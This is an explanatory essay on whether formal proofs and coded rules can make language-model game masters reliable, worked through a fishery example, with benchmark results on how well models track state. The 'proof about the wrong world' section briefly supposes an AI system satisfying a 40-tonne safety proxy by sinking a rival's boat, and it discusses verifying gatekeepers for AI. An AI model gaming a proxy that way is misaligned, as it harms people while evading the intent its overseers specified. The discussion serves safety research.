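*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) represents a game as a graph called a multi-agent influence diagram. The graph's variables are chance events, players' decisions and payoffs, and its arrows show which variables depend on which. One decision is strategically relevant to another if making the second well requires a player to consider how the first is made. Checking for strategic relevance can show whether oversight can deter anyone. If the inspector's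 report never affects Ben's payoff, the inspector's decision is not strategically relevant to Ben's, and a stricter inspector would not change what a rational Ben does. Koller and Milch also use strategic relevance to split a large game into smaller ones that a computer can solve in sequence. In *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) add that the diagrams can represent many games more compactly than the classic game tree, and they provide open-source software for analysing the diagrams.

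Structural causal games, which Hammond and others developed later, add equations for how each variable results from its causes and from random background factors. Changing one variable and recalculating the rest shows what would have happened otherwise, so these games can express whether one player's action harmed another. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a similar causal definition of harm, in which an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

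Suppose Ana's utility is next season's stock divided by 100, and the default is 1. Ben's night catch of 15 tonnes reduces the next stock from 100 to 81.25 tonnes. Her utility is then 0.8125 when it could have been 1, so he has harmed her. With a default of 0.8, the same catch harms nobody. The modeller has to choose the default, and Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition only a starting point.

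Leibo and colleagues object that modellers must supply payoffs from outside. This objection applies to influence diagrams and structural causal games, which need payoffs to determine what a player should do or whether someone ended up worse off, but not to alternating-time temporal logic, which describes what players can force without assigning numbers to what they want.

### Checking the forty-tonne property

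The fishery shows what such a check involves. The property is that the stock never falls below 40 tonnes in ten seasons, whatever Ben does. A state $(t, x)$ records how many seasons have passed and how many tonnes are in the water when the next season opens. Each season Ana and Ben simultaneously choose how much to land, the regrowth formula gives the next stock, and after ten seasons nothing changes any more. If they try to land more than there is, the stock drops to zero. The property is then

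$$(0, 100) \models \langle\langle \text{Ana} \rangle\rangle\, \Box\, (x \geq 40).$$

The sign $\models$ means that the formula on the right is true in the state on the left, and $\Box$ means "always". The whole formula means that Ana has a strategy that keeps the stock at 40 tonnes or more, starting from 100, whatever Ben chooses. Alur and colleagues use a formula of the same form to express that a controller can keep a machine within its safe states.

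"Whatever Ben does" means "whichever of his listed moves he makes". If he could land 100 tonnes in a season, he could empty the sea at once and the property would be false. Let $b$ be the most his boat can land in a season.

The check works backwards from the end. Let $w_k$ be the smallest stock from which Ana can still succeed with $k$ seasons left. With none left, 40 tonnes are enough, so $w_0 = 40$. With one more season to go, Ana does best by landing nothing and Ben does most damage by landing $b$, since a larger catch never increases the next stock. The stock $x$ must therefore satisfy $1.25\,(x - b) \geq w_{k-1}$, which gives

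$$w_k = \max\{40,\; b + 0.8\,w_{k-1}\}.$$

| Seasons left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock needed if Ben can land 20 tonnes | 40 | 52 | 61.6 | 69.3 | 75.4 | 80.3 | 84.3 | 93.6 |
| Stock needed if Ben can land 25 tonnes | 40 | 57 | 70.6 | 81.5 | 90.2 | 97.1 | 102.7 | – |

If Ben's boat holds 20 tonnes, Ana needs a starting stock of 93.6 tonnes and has 100, so the property holds. If it holds 25 tonnes, she would need 102.7 tonnes for the stock to last six seasons, but the stock never exceeds 100. The failed check also shows how the property fails. If Ben lands 25 tonnes every season, the stock falls to 93.8, 85.9, 76.2, 64.0, 48.7 and finally 29.6 tonnes, even if Ana catches nothing. In whole tonnes, the largest boat for which the property holds is 21 tonnes. If Ana also insists on landing her quota of 10 tonnes each season, Ben's boat can hold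 at most 11 tonnes.

A model checker, a program that does this kind of check automatically, needs no algebra. If it rounds the stock down to whole tonnes, there are 101 stock levels and 11 values of $t$, or 1,111 states. The program first marks every state below 40 tonnes as lost. It then marks every state in which, whatever Ana does, Ben has a reply that leads to a lost state, and it repeats this step until nothing changes. Alur and colleagues show that the time needed grows in proportion to the size of the game structure and the length of the formula. But the number of states typically grows exponentially with the length of the description. Adding twenty yes-or-no facts about the village would multiply the 1,111 states by about a million.

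Ana also cannot see the stock, whereas the standard version of the logic assumes that players know the state. Alur and colleagues prove that when players have only partial information, no algorithm can answer all such questions. This is not a problem here, because Ana needs no information to stay in harbour.

### What the proof covers

With a 20-tonne boat, Ben has 21 choices each season and about 17 trillion possible sequences of catches over ten seasons. The proof covers all of them, including any that Ben would choose only if he knew nobody was watching.

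It even covers some of what happens after the bribe, although the formal game could not represent Ben's offer. The property concerns only fish in the water, and a secret landing reduces the stock as much as a recorded one. As long as Ben's total catch stays within his boat's capacity, it makes no difference whether he bribed anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues require this kind of caution of the world model, which must include all relevant effects and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing too much. A formal model can therefore be safe against tricks its author never thought of, provided their effects stay within its limits.

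If Ben spends his illegal profits on a second boat, $b$ is too small and the proof no longer applies. The proof also depends on the initial count. If the stock started at 90 tonnes instead of 100 and Ben landed 20 tonnes every season, it would fall to about 25 tonnes after nine seasons. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not supply such starting values, which must come from data.

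We can also bound how much doubts about a model weaken its guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ in each of $n$ steps, a property proved in the model holds in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Over ten seasons, an $\epsilon$ of 1% gives a probability of at least 90%, and an $\epsilon$ of 5% gives at least 59%. The proof doesn't give a value for $\epsilon$, so someone has to estimate it from evidence about fish and fishers.

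### What a game master lacks

A game master is also a mathematical object under the sampling equations, because the language model assigns a probability to every possible next text. A whole simulation is therefore a stochastic process. If its state includes the full memories of the players and the game master, and any values the code stores, the next state depends only on the current state and chance.

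*Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2025) defines a text-mediated stochastic game as a tuple $(\mathcal{P}, \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \Omega, O, P, R)$ of players, states, joint actions, joint observations, an observation function, a transition function and rewards. It differs from other stochastic games in that each player's possible observations are all strings of text. When a language model is a player, a parser turns the model's answer into a legal action or reports that it cannot.

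The text in this definition is only an interface to a game with a finite set of states and a transition function. Dilkes and colleagues tested their agents on Snake and Frozen Lake, two grid games with coded rules. When an observation gives the position of the snake's head, it is correct if it matches the program's record. In a Concordia simulation, only the grounded variables have such a record. For everything else, the modeller would have to treat the texts as the states. Language models process text as word fragments called tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible memories only 1,000 tokens long has about 4,700 digits.

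A bigger difficulty than size is that a game master comes with no function $[\![\cdot]\!]$ that maps a text $s$ to the state $[\![s]\!]$ of the fishery it describes. A concurrent game structure, by contrast, comes with a labelling that determines what is true in each state. In the game master's event statement about the bribe, Ben unloaded 15 tonnes after dark and the ledger stayed shut. The reader has to decide whether 65 tonnes remain and whether the inspector has broken the law. Researchers can have a second language model decide, but then their result also depends on how that model interprets the text.

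Nor does anything determine when two texts describe the same state. "65 tonnes are left" and "35 of the 100 tonnes are gone" should make no difference to what happens next. For a function $[\![\cdot]\!]$ to turn the process over texts into a game over fishery states, it would have to satisfy

$$[\![s]\!] = [\![s']\!] \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr\big([\![s_{\text{next}}]\!] \in B \mid s, a\big) = \Pr\big([\![s_{\text{next}}]\!] \in B \mid s', a\big)$$

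for every joint action $a$ and every set $B$ of fishery states. The regrowth formula satisfies this automatically because it takes only numbers as input. A language model takes in the wording, and after one of the two sentences it may be more likely to write a strict inspector. In that case the simulation has a transition function over texts but none over states of the fishery.

A language model normally gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the sampling settings discard unlikely tokens, the simulation can produce any text, including one in which a disease kills all the fish. If the game master's text determines the stock, the claim that the stock never falls below 40 tonnes is then trivially false. Researchers would instead have to estimate the probability of a collapse, which they can do from sampled runs with a known margin of error. Discarding unlikely tokens makes some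 texts impossible, but the network's weights determine which ones.

A proof about the game master would therefore have to be about those weights and hold for every sentence Ben might write. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a large literature on proving properties of neural networks, but these properties typically relate a network's inputs to its outputs. Here both are texts, so the proof would still need a definition of which texts describe a collapse. The experimenter would also need a new proof after switching to another language model.

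In principle, a modeller could bridge the gap with what Dalrymple and colleagues call a sound abstraction. This is a simpler set of states, linked to the detailed ones, whose rules allow everything the detailed system can do. To build one for a game master, the modeller would have to define how texts correspond to fishery states and then prove that the network never does anything the simpler rules forbid. That is much harder than writing the regrowth formula directly.

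### A proof about the wrong world

The fishery proof took only a few lines because the model omits almost everything about Ana and Ben. That omission is also the main objection to the formal approach. If the omitted parts decide what happens, we learn little about the world from a correct proof about the model, and the proof may give us false confidence. The 40-tonne limit is only a proxy for a healthy fishery, and an AI system in charge of Ana's boat could meet it by sinking Ben's. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that measures of this kind tend to fail once a capable system optimises for them.

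Zac Hatfield-Dodds presses the objection with an example from biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and a system that certifies a sequence as low-risk. Hatfield-Dodds replies that proofs of biological safety would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in humans does. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes using AI to write formally verified software but denies that this can replace work on the safety of AI itself.

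The objection is weaker against a proof that a machine will refuse every sequence on a fixed list, since that proof concerns only the machine and the list. It is much stronger against a proof that a new sequence is harmless. Simulated societies are closer to the second case, because harm in a society depends on how people and AI agents react to one another.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a doubtful model yields a weaker guarantee. For the fishery, this could mean allowing for a second boat. But each allowance makes the property harder to prove, and with enough of them it becomes false, as it already did with a 25-tonne boat. If a modeller includes everything Ben might conceivably do, such as poisoning the water, no strategy of Ana's can protect the stock.

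They also argue that an AI system can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow as easily as they suggest, because the AI system needs only one plan that works, while the verifier has to rule out every harmful plan. The system's knowledge of the world may also be stored in its weights in a form that humans can't audit.

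Their most persuasive reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least states them. Anyone can question the 21-tonne limit on Ben's boat, whereas a game master's assumptions about how often inspectors take bribes are spread across its weights. A stated assumption can still be false, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system in use and switching to a backup when observations contradict the model. In the fishery, a survey that found fewer fish than the formula allows would be such a contradiction, though it would help only if it came early enough.

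### The Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds *Safeguarded AI*, a research programme built on similar ideas. Dalrymple first led the programme and has since handed it over to Nora Ammann. The original 2024 plan aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should only operate behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

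In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on such gatekeepers has become less likely. AI has also advanced faster than expected. The programme has therefore moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for formal modelling and verification. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) had said it expected many of the AI capabilities it needed to arrive soon anyway. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

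Its first applications are in cybersecurity, and ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are correct. Ammann points to an earlier American defence programme in which formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a crewed helicopter. But the effort needed for proofs grew quickly with the size of the system, and AI could reduce that effort.

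Software is also the most favourable case for the formal approach, because code has a precise meaning. The model still has to describe the hardware and the attackers, but nobody needs to predict how an inspector will respond to an offer. Success with software would show that proofs can come to take little effort to produce, but it would not show whether anyone can write an adequate model of a society.

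Ammann also expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which humans will have to check carefully. The programme aims to extend its tools to epidemics, ecosystems and economies. The causes in such scientific models are uncertain, so Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

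## The case for keeping state and rules in code

A hybrid design handles quantities, such as the tonnes of fish in the fishery proof, separately from social exchanges, such as the favour between neighbours in Ben's offer. A program holds the state of the world and applies the rules during play. A language model only interprets what players write and, once the program has worked out the results, narrates them. Concordia's grounded variables partly achieve this, but its game master usually writes the event first, and code then updates the numbers to match.

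### One step through the program

The programmer first lists the operations that can change the world. Each has a name, typed parameters, preconditions and effects. In the fishery, `land(player, tonnes)` could require that the catch be no larger than the boat's capacity or the remaining stock. It would then subtract the catch from the stock, add it to the player's landings and record it in the ledger.

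Suppose Ana writes "Ana takes her boat out and lands 10 tonnes." The language model parses her sentence into `land(Ana, 10)`. Code checks the preconditions against the stored state and finds 100 tonnes in the water and room in the boat. It then commits all three effects together, which leaves 90 tonnes in the water and puts 10 in the ledger. The language model writes the event statement only after the commit, from a prompt that contains the committed figures.

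In the notation of the sampling equations, with $s_t$ for the stored state and $u_t$ for the operation, one step is

$$u_t \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t),$$

$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} T(s_t, u_t) & \text{if } u_t \text{ meets its preconditions in } s_t,\\ s_t & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

$$e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, u_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The language model $p$ appears in the first and last lines. The function $T$ in the middle is ordinary code that anyone can read. If the check fails, the state doesn't change and the narrator tells Ana why. An odd event statement can affect later states only through what the players do after reading it.

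### What the code guarantees

Let $x$ be the stock in the water and $h_A$ and $h_B$ the season's landings so far. A landing of $q$ tonnes lowers $x$ by $q$ and raises $h_A$ or $h_B$ by $q$, so the sum $x + h_A + h_B$ stays the same. If no other operation changes these numbers until the program applies the regrowth formula between seasons, the sum is constant within a season, and no fish can appear from nothing, whatever the players or the language model write. The proof only requires checking each operation once, so it holds for runs of any length and for any language model.

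The same list guarantees that the ledger always matches the landings, because the only operation that lands fish also writes the ledger entry. This is a defect in a study of corruption. The program gives AI agents no way to hide part of their catch, so a researcher could not learn whether they would.

A program can search a game's possible states when a proof by hand would be too laborious. *RPGBENCH* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which tests language models as engines for text role-playing games, uses this method. Each game has numerical variables, and events with conditions and effects. Starting from the opening state, a checker tries every available event, then every event available after that, until it finds no new states or exceeds ten million states. A game is valid if the player can win, the player can lose, and every event can occur. Only 125 of the 500 games requested from five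 language models were valid, although one model accounted for many of the failures because it seldom produced the required format. The search can find faults that a reader could easily miss, such as a quest that nobody can finish.

### How well language models keep the books

The hybrid design adds work for the programmer, which is worthwhile only if language models keep state badly by themselves. Yu and colleagues measured this by having eight models run the valid games for ten rounds. In each round, the model listed the events that started or ended, narrated them and wrote out the new value of every variable. A program, not a language model, then counted two kinds of error. An event condition error is an event that occurred when its condition was false or that had the wrong outcome. A variable update error is a number that did not change as the event required. GPT-4o also scored how interesting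 each story was, from 0 to 1.

| Language model | Rounds without error | Event condition errors | Variable update errors | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.5% | 9.4% | 3.4% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 69.3% | 8.8% | 4.7% | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.4% | 8.1% | 8.5% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.7% | 16.5% | 15.3% | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.3% | 6.2% | 30.8% | 0.72 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the fewest event errors of the eight models and told the most interesting stories, but it got almost a third of the variables wrong. Code could have done that arithmetic without error, so these results are a good argument for dividing the work between the model and code.

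These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones probably do better, but *EnvSimBench* (2026) still found a large gap between language models and a deterministic program. When an operation left the state unchanged, the models correctly predicted no change 97 to 100% of the time. When an operation changed the state, the best models matched the program's changes in only 22 to 23% of cases.

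Free-text narrators also contradict themselves over longer stories. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) turned 100 film plots into interactive stories and set an adversarial player against the narrator. Other language models, acting as auditors, tracked established facts and ended the run at the first confirmed conflict with those facts, the plot's rules or the player's input. GPT-5.2, the best narrator, got through 20 turns without a conflict in 42% of the stories, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 4% per turn. The auditors can err, but human experts who reviewed 100 results disputed only four.

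A better memory prevented only some contradictions. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a system that organises and summarises its past, conflicts with the plot's rules fell from 26% of runs to 4%. Conflicts with established facts fell only from 60% to 59%, although the runs lasted longer, so the rate per turn fell by about a quarter. The narrator also ignored the player's input more often, perhaps because the summaries lost detail. A narrator with a locked door recorded in its memory can still write that someone walks through it, but a precondition in code would prevent this.

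The most direct comparison of free text with coded updates is in *You Have Thirteen Hours in Which to Solve the Labyrinth* (Song, Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2024), where GPT-4 ran a tabletop game based on the film *Labyrinth*. In some versions, GPT-4 could change the game state only by calling functions such as "add item" or "create character". In another, it rewrote the state directly. On 30 short test cases, each tried three times, GPT-4 produced the correct new state 46.1% of the time with state functions, 42.2% when it also had a dice-rolling function, and 26.7% when it rewrote the state. With so few cases, chance could account for part of the gap.

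Seven people also rated whole scenes for consistency, and their scores complicate the picture.

| What GPT-4 could use | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| State functions and dice function | 4.39 |
| Dice function only | 3.98 |
| No functions, but it rewrote the state | 3.70 |
| No functions and no maintained state | 3.69 |
| No functions, and the state never changed | 3.42 |
| State functions only | 3.36 |

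The version with the most accurate updates on the short tests got the lowest score in actual play. Without the dice function, scenes often stalled while everyone waited for a roll that never came, and GPT-4 called the state functions too often, adding new complications before it had resolved the old ones. Coded state helped only when code could also resolve the players' attempts. In the fishery, an accurate ledger is of little use without a rule for who gets the last 15.6 tonnes.

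### Formulas that code or the model can write

*Simulation Streams* (Sunehag and Leibo, 2025) starts from what goes wrong when someone simply asks a chatbot to simulate a world. The chatbot drops the required format and summarises several steps at once. It can see information that a character should not have, breaks the world's rules and loses track of inventories. These errors compound over a long run.

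The proposed solution splits the simulation into small steps called operators. Each operator uses a formula to give a variable a new value. A stated condition determines whether that formula comes from the programmer or the language model. The program also chooses which earlier lines go into the prompt. In the fishery, it could leave Ana's catch out of every prompt for Ben, so his player could not use the figure even by accident.

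In one example, an agent searches for cheese on a grid of five by five cells. The language model writes a plan and a move $m$, and code calculates the new horizontal position as

$$x' = \max\{0,\; \min\{4,\; x + m\}\}.$$

Code also checks whether the new cell contains cheese. The model therefore cannot leave the grid or declare success in an empty cell. But the formula does not limit $m$, so a model that wrote 4 could cross the whole grid in one step. Code enforces only what the programmer wrote, which may be less than the programmer intended.

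Sunehag and Leibo also simulated three characters playing catch, in ten runs of 25 steps each. A character that made an invalid move, such as throwing a ball that someone else was holding, got one chance to revise its turn. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed consistent through all 250 of each character's decisions, while Gemini 1.5 Flash made considerably more mistakes. In a longer test, a simulated economy with eight markets ran for 250 steps and produced recurring cycles. These experiments compared language models within the same framework, but none ran the same scenes in free text, so they cannot show how much the operators contributed.

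### Changes that code must approve

In Simulation Streams, the programmer decides in advance which variable each step may change. Huang, Li and Fang let the language model propose the changes instead. In *Orchestrated Reality* (2026), they describe a game world for one human player as

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \Omega, O, F, \rho_0).$$

A state in $\mathcal{S}$ is a collection of structured files, one for each town, character or quest. An action in $\mathcal{A}$ has a type, such as "move" or "give", and parameters. $\Omega$ contains the possible narrations, and $O$ gives their probabilities in each state. $F$ is the transition function, and $\rho_0$ gives the probability of each starting state. This is close to the stochastic game for the fishery, but with one player.

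The transition has four stages. The program gathers the relevant part of the state into a prompt. The language model then returns a narration and a list of proposed changes. Code validates each change $\delta$ by the test

$$\text{Valid}(\delta) = \text{SchemaOK}(\delta) \wedge \text{PermOK}(\delta) \wedge \text{RuleOK}(\delta),$$

and finally applies the valid ones. The schema test asks whether the change has the right format for the field. The permission test asks whether whoever proposes the change may make it, and the rule test applies the rules of the game. When a player enters a tavern in Huang and colleagues' example, the model describes the heavy door and proposes to set the player's position to the tavern. Players may change their own position and no rule bars them from a public tavern, so the program updates the file. It also logs the change with a digital fingerprint of the state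 before and after, which lets anyone reconstruct how the world reached its present state.

As the formula stands, the program tests each change separately, applies those that pass and drops the rest. This can leave the state inconsistent. Suppose the model proposes to add 15 tonnes to Ben's landings and subtract 15 from the stock, but Ben's player has no permission to edit the stock. The first change passes and the second fails, so Ben's landings rise by 15 tonnes while the stock stays the same. To prevent this, the program has to test the changes as a set. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this by trying all the proposed effects on a copy of the state and then accepting or rejecting the whole proposal.

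Neither study isolated the benefit of validation. Huang and colleagues report 15 incidents chosen from three months of game logs from about five testers, and their pilot comparison was too small to estimate an effect. Long and colleagues report that their system produced more faithful and consistent simulations than prompting alone across nine environments, including computer terminals, an online shop and text games. But their system also used rules and examples extracted from earlier traces, which could explain much of the improvement.

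### When no operation fits

No operation on the list matches Ben's offer to the inspector. The list contains `land` and perhaps `repair`, but nothing for a secret landing of 15 tonnes. The designer can have the program reject the offer, map it to the nearest operation, or let the language model propose a new rule.

| Response | Operation | Fish left (tonnes) | Ben's ledger entry (tonnes) | Next season's stock (tonnes) |
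|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the offer | none | 80 | 10 | 100 |
| Treat it as a landing | `land(Ben, 15)` | 65 | 25 | 81.25 |
| Treat it as a repair | `repair(Ben, inspector's boat)` | 80 | 10 | 100 |
| Add a rule | `land_secretly(Ben, 15)` | 65 | 10 | 81.25 |

Rejecting an action that the program cannot represent keeps every proof intact and leaves an entry in the trace, so researchers can count how often players wanted to do such things. Mapping the action to one the program allows is more dangerous because the state doesn't show that the player chose something else. The program would record Ben as either openly breaking the quota or repairing a boat out of kindness, although he chose neither.

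The third response is the method in *STORY2GAME* (Zhou, Basavatia and colleagues, 2025). When a player tries something new in this text game, a language model writes preconditions and effects for the action, and the system turns them into code. It can also add missing objects and properties. If a player breaks a bucket, the bucket gets a "broken" property, and the language model reviews the older actions that involve the bucket, so filling it with water may now require that it be intact. A new rule for secret landings would need the same review of existing operations, such as any that rely on an honest inspector.

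Zhou and colleagues tried 90 new actions with GPT-4o mini. About 80% became working code and about 60% did what a person would expect, so roughly a quarter of the rules that ran were wrong. They give the example of a rule for dropping a bag that labels the bag "dropped" but leaves it in the player's inventory, so the player still carries it from room to room. A faulty rule for secret landings might similarly set `secret_catch = true` but leave all 80 tonnes in the water. Code could test new rules against the conservation law before accepting them. This test would reject a rule that gave Ben fish without taking them from the sea, but it would miss the faulty landing rule, because no fish had moved. Even a correct rule for secret landings would end the guarantee that the ledger matches the landings.

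A designer who expects bribery can include the secret landing from the start and ask the language model only whether the inspector agrees. Vezhnevets and colleagues similarly advise users who want a faithful model to code the mechanisms that matter most for the research question and leave the remaining details to the game master. If the inspector agrees with probability $r$, the expected stock next season is $100 - 18.75\,r$ tonnes. Researchers can estimate $r$ by asking the model many times, or they can check which conclusions hold for every value from 0 to 1. Neither approach provides evidence about real inspectors, but both confine the researchers' uncertainty to one explicit number.

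A language model can also decide which actions are allowed. *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplified Dungeons & Dragons game with a map, dice and enemy statistics in code. Before the game master responds to a player's action, a second language model, the judge, decides whether the action fits the rules and the story. The judge can handle actions that no programmer listed, but its decisions also reflect the model's own assumptions about the world. It rejected a player's attempt to shoot an arrow at a ghost because ghosts are not physical. It also told a female character that a girl should not explore the dungeon alone, although it allowed a male character to do so.

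Nine experienced players tried the game, and the judge rejected at least one action from every one of them. Six of the nine thought the rejections were mostly legitimate. A game like this has coded state, but some of its preconditions exist only in the judge's weights, so nobody can prove which actions it will permit. A judge like this in the fishery might reject Ben's bribe because bribery is wrong, and the simulation would again contain no corruption.

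### The parser

Even when every rule is in code, a language model still has to turn the players' sentences into operations. Suppose Ana writes "I would land 15 tonnes if Ben did, but I'm staying in harbour," and the model returns `land(Ana, 15)`. The operation meets its preconditions and the books balance, so the program commits a legal transition that Ana did not choose.

Conservation of fish still holds after this error because it holds for every sequence of operations, including mistaken ones. A guarantee about what a player can achieve may fail. The forty-tonne property holds against Ben's 20-tonne boat if Ana stays in harbour. But if the parser misreads her once in the first season and records a 15-tonne catch for her, Ben can reduce the stock to 28.5 tonnes by the start of the eighth season, even if she catches nothing afterwards. A parser that has an independent 1% chance of misreading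 each sentence will get at least one of the 20 decisions in ten seasons wrong in about 18% of runs.

The ablation by Song and colleagues suggests that this step can be a serious weakness. With state functions, GPT-4 could make only the changes the functions allowed, yet it still reached the correct state less than half the time. Functions block some impossible changes but cannot ensure that the model calls the right one, or any at all.

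The problem is harder to see in *Orchestrated Reality*, which has no separate parsing step. The formal model treats the player's action as an input, but Huang and colleagues explain that their program infers the action from the changes the language model proposes. If the model misreads the player, the program records the misreading as the action, and the validation has nothing to compare it with.

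The narration can go wrong too. Huang and colleagues do not validate the prose, and in one 24-turn session a character's missing finger moved from one hand to the other. In *CriticaLLM*, six of the nine players noticed mismatches between the story and the map. Such errors don't change the stored state, but players base their decisions on what they read. If the narrator wrongly tells Ben that the sea is nearly empty, he may rush to take what is left, and the program will carry out his decision. Code can reduce this risk by printing the important figures next to the prose.

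Defenders of the hybrid design can reply that its remaining errors are much easier to find than those in a free-text trace, which has no fixed record to check against. If the program logs each sentence beside the operation it produced, a person can read a few hundred pairs and estimate how often the parser fails. The program can also show Ana a fixed sentence, such as "You will land 15 tonnes", for her to confirm before anything changes.

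This reply is convincing for catches, votes and payments, where a sentence usually has one correct reading. It is weaker for threats, hints and promises, because people may disagree about whether Ben has made an offer. Researchers can avoid the parser by having players choose from a menu, but then players can't make moves that nobody listed, such as Ben's bribe.

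## How accurately language models predict the consequences of actions

A parser that misreads Ana's action can spoil a run even when every rule is in code. If the language model also decides what her action does, it has to get ordinary cause and effect right. Nobody can say which response to Ben's bribe would have been correct, but if Ana lands 10 tonnes from a stock of 100, the stock must fall to 90. Most tests of language models as simulated worlds use cases like Ana's landing, where a program can supply the right answer.

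### Text games with known answers

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of this kind in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* They recorded 76,369 transitions from 31 text games about science and common sense, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that follows. A state is a structured list of objects and their properties, so a program can compare the model's answer with the game's actual next state. The researchers tested GPT-4 on 2,954 of the transitions, giving it the true current state, the action and usually a description of the rules, and asking it to produce the next state.

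When the state changed, GPT-4 got at most 59.9% of the new states exactly right. Wang and colleagues also separated the direct effects of an action from the changes that then happen on their own. When someone turns on a tap, for example, the direct effect is that the tap is on, and the cup in the sink then fills with water. GPT-4 correctly predicted up to 77.1% of direct effects but at most 49.7% of the changes that happened on their own. In the fishery, Ana's landing would be a direct effect, while the stock would regrow on its own. Errors were most common where the answer required arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, as with temperatures.

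The task was manageable for people. Four of the researchers got 80% right on a sample from five games on which GPT-4 had done badly. The sample was chosen so that GPT-4 was right about half the time.

Wang and colleagues then estimated that such errors would reduce accuracy to $0.599^{10} \approx 0.006$, or less than 1%, after ten steps of simulation. They concluded that language models were not yet reliable simulators.

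### What the ten-step figure assumes

Let $C_t$ mean that the model gets step $t$ right. The probability that all ten steps are right is

$$P(C_1 \cap \dots \cap C_{10}) = \prod_{t=1}^{10} P(C_t \mid C_1, \dots, C_{t-1}).$$

Replacing every factor with 0.599 assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at each step. The benchmark cannot test this assumption, because every question starts from the true state. If some situations are always easy and others always hard, errors cluster. With 59.9% accuracy at every step, the probability of getting all ten steps right could be anywhere from zero, if every run contains at least one error, to 59.9%, if the same runs are right at every step.

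The calculation also assumes that a wrong state never becomes right again. Suppose a correct state stays correct with probability $a$ and a wrong one returns to the correct value with probability $r$. The probability $q_t$ that the state is correct after $t$ steps then follows

$$q_{t+1} = a\,q_t + r\,(1 - q_t), \qquad q_0 = 1.$$

With $a = 0.599$ and no repair, $q_{10}$ is 0.6%. With a repair probability of only 10% per step, it is about 20%.

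Whether an error disappears depends on the world's dynamics. Suppose Ana and Ben keep to their quota but the game master leaves 82 tonnes in the water instead of 80. The fish grow to 102.5 tonnes, and the ceiling reduces this to 100, which removes the error. If the game master leaves 78 tonnes, the next season opens with 97.5 tonnes rather than 100, and the gap grows by a quarter every season. By the start of the eleventh season it is 18.6 tonnes, even if the game master makes no further mistake.

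In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether errors accumulate. They trained two small language models on recorded interactions with text environments and had other language models act inside the simulated versions. They then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment and divided the success rate on replay by the success rate of agents that had acted in the real environment from the start. A ratio near 1 means that actions chosen in the simulation work about as well in the real environment as actions chosen there.

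In TextWorld, a collection of text adventures, the simulator based on Qwen 2.5 7B reproduced 70.6% of single responses word for word. If errors were independent, about 3% of ten-step runs would have no mismatch. The agents' actions still succeeded in 91.6% of replays, compared with 99.5% for agents in the real game, a ratio of 0.92. Li and colleagues point out that exact matching underestimates accuracy because different wordings can describe the same state. Replay can overestimate accuracy, since a plan may succeed even if the simulation was wrong about something the plan did not depend on.

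The figure of less than 1% is therefore a poor guide to how simulations fail, but it is still a fair warning that predicting single steps well is not enough to make a whole simulation accurate.

### Errors about explicit rules

A game master may misapply rules even when they are in its prompt. In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a model of only 1.5 billion parameters on the 2024 text games. They first fine-tuned it on example answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward predictions that matched the game's next state.

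| Model | State unchanged | State changed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, fine-tuned on examples | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| Small model, after reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

GPT-4's 51.6% is below 59.9% because it comes from a version of the test in which the model listed only the changes. The small model's overall score is almost as high as GPT-4's, but much of its gain came from cases in which nothing happens. A simulator that always reported no change would score very well on those cases but would be useless as a game master.

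*EnvSimBench* found the same gap between unchanged and changed states in much larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It tests models on 400 operations from 167 simulated software systems. For each operation, the model receives the complete current state and the operation's program code, which gives it the rules explicitly. The reference answer comes from running that code. Accuracy depended heavily on how many values the operation changed.

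| Values that change | Correct new state, lowest to highest of seven models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 0–8% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% |

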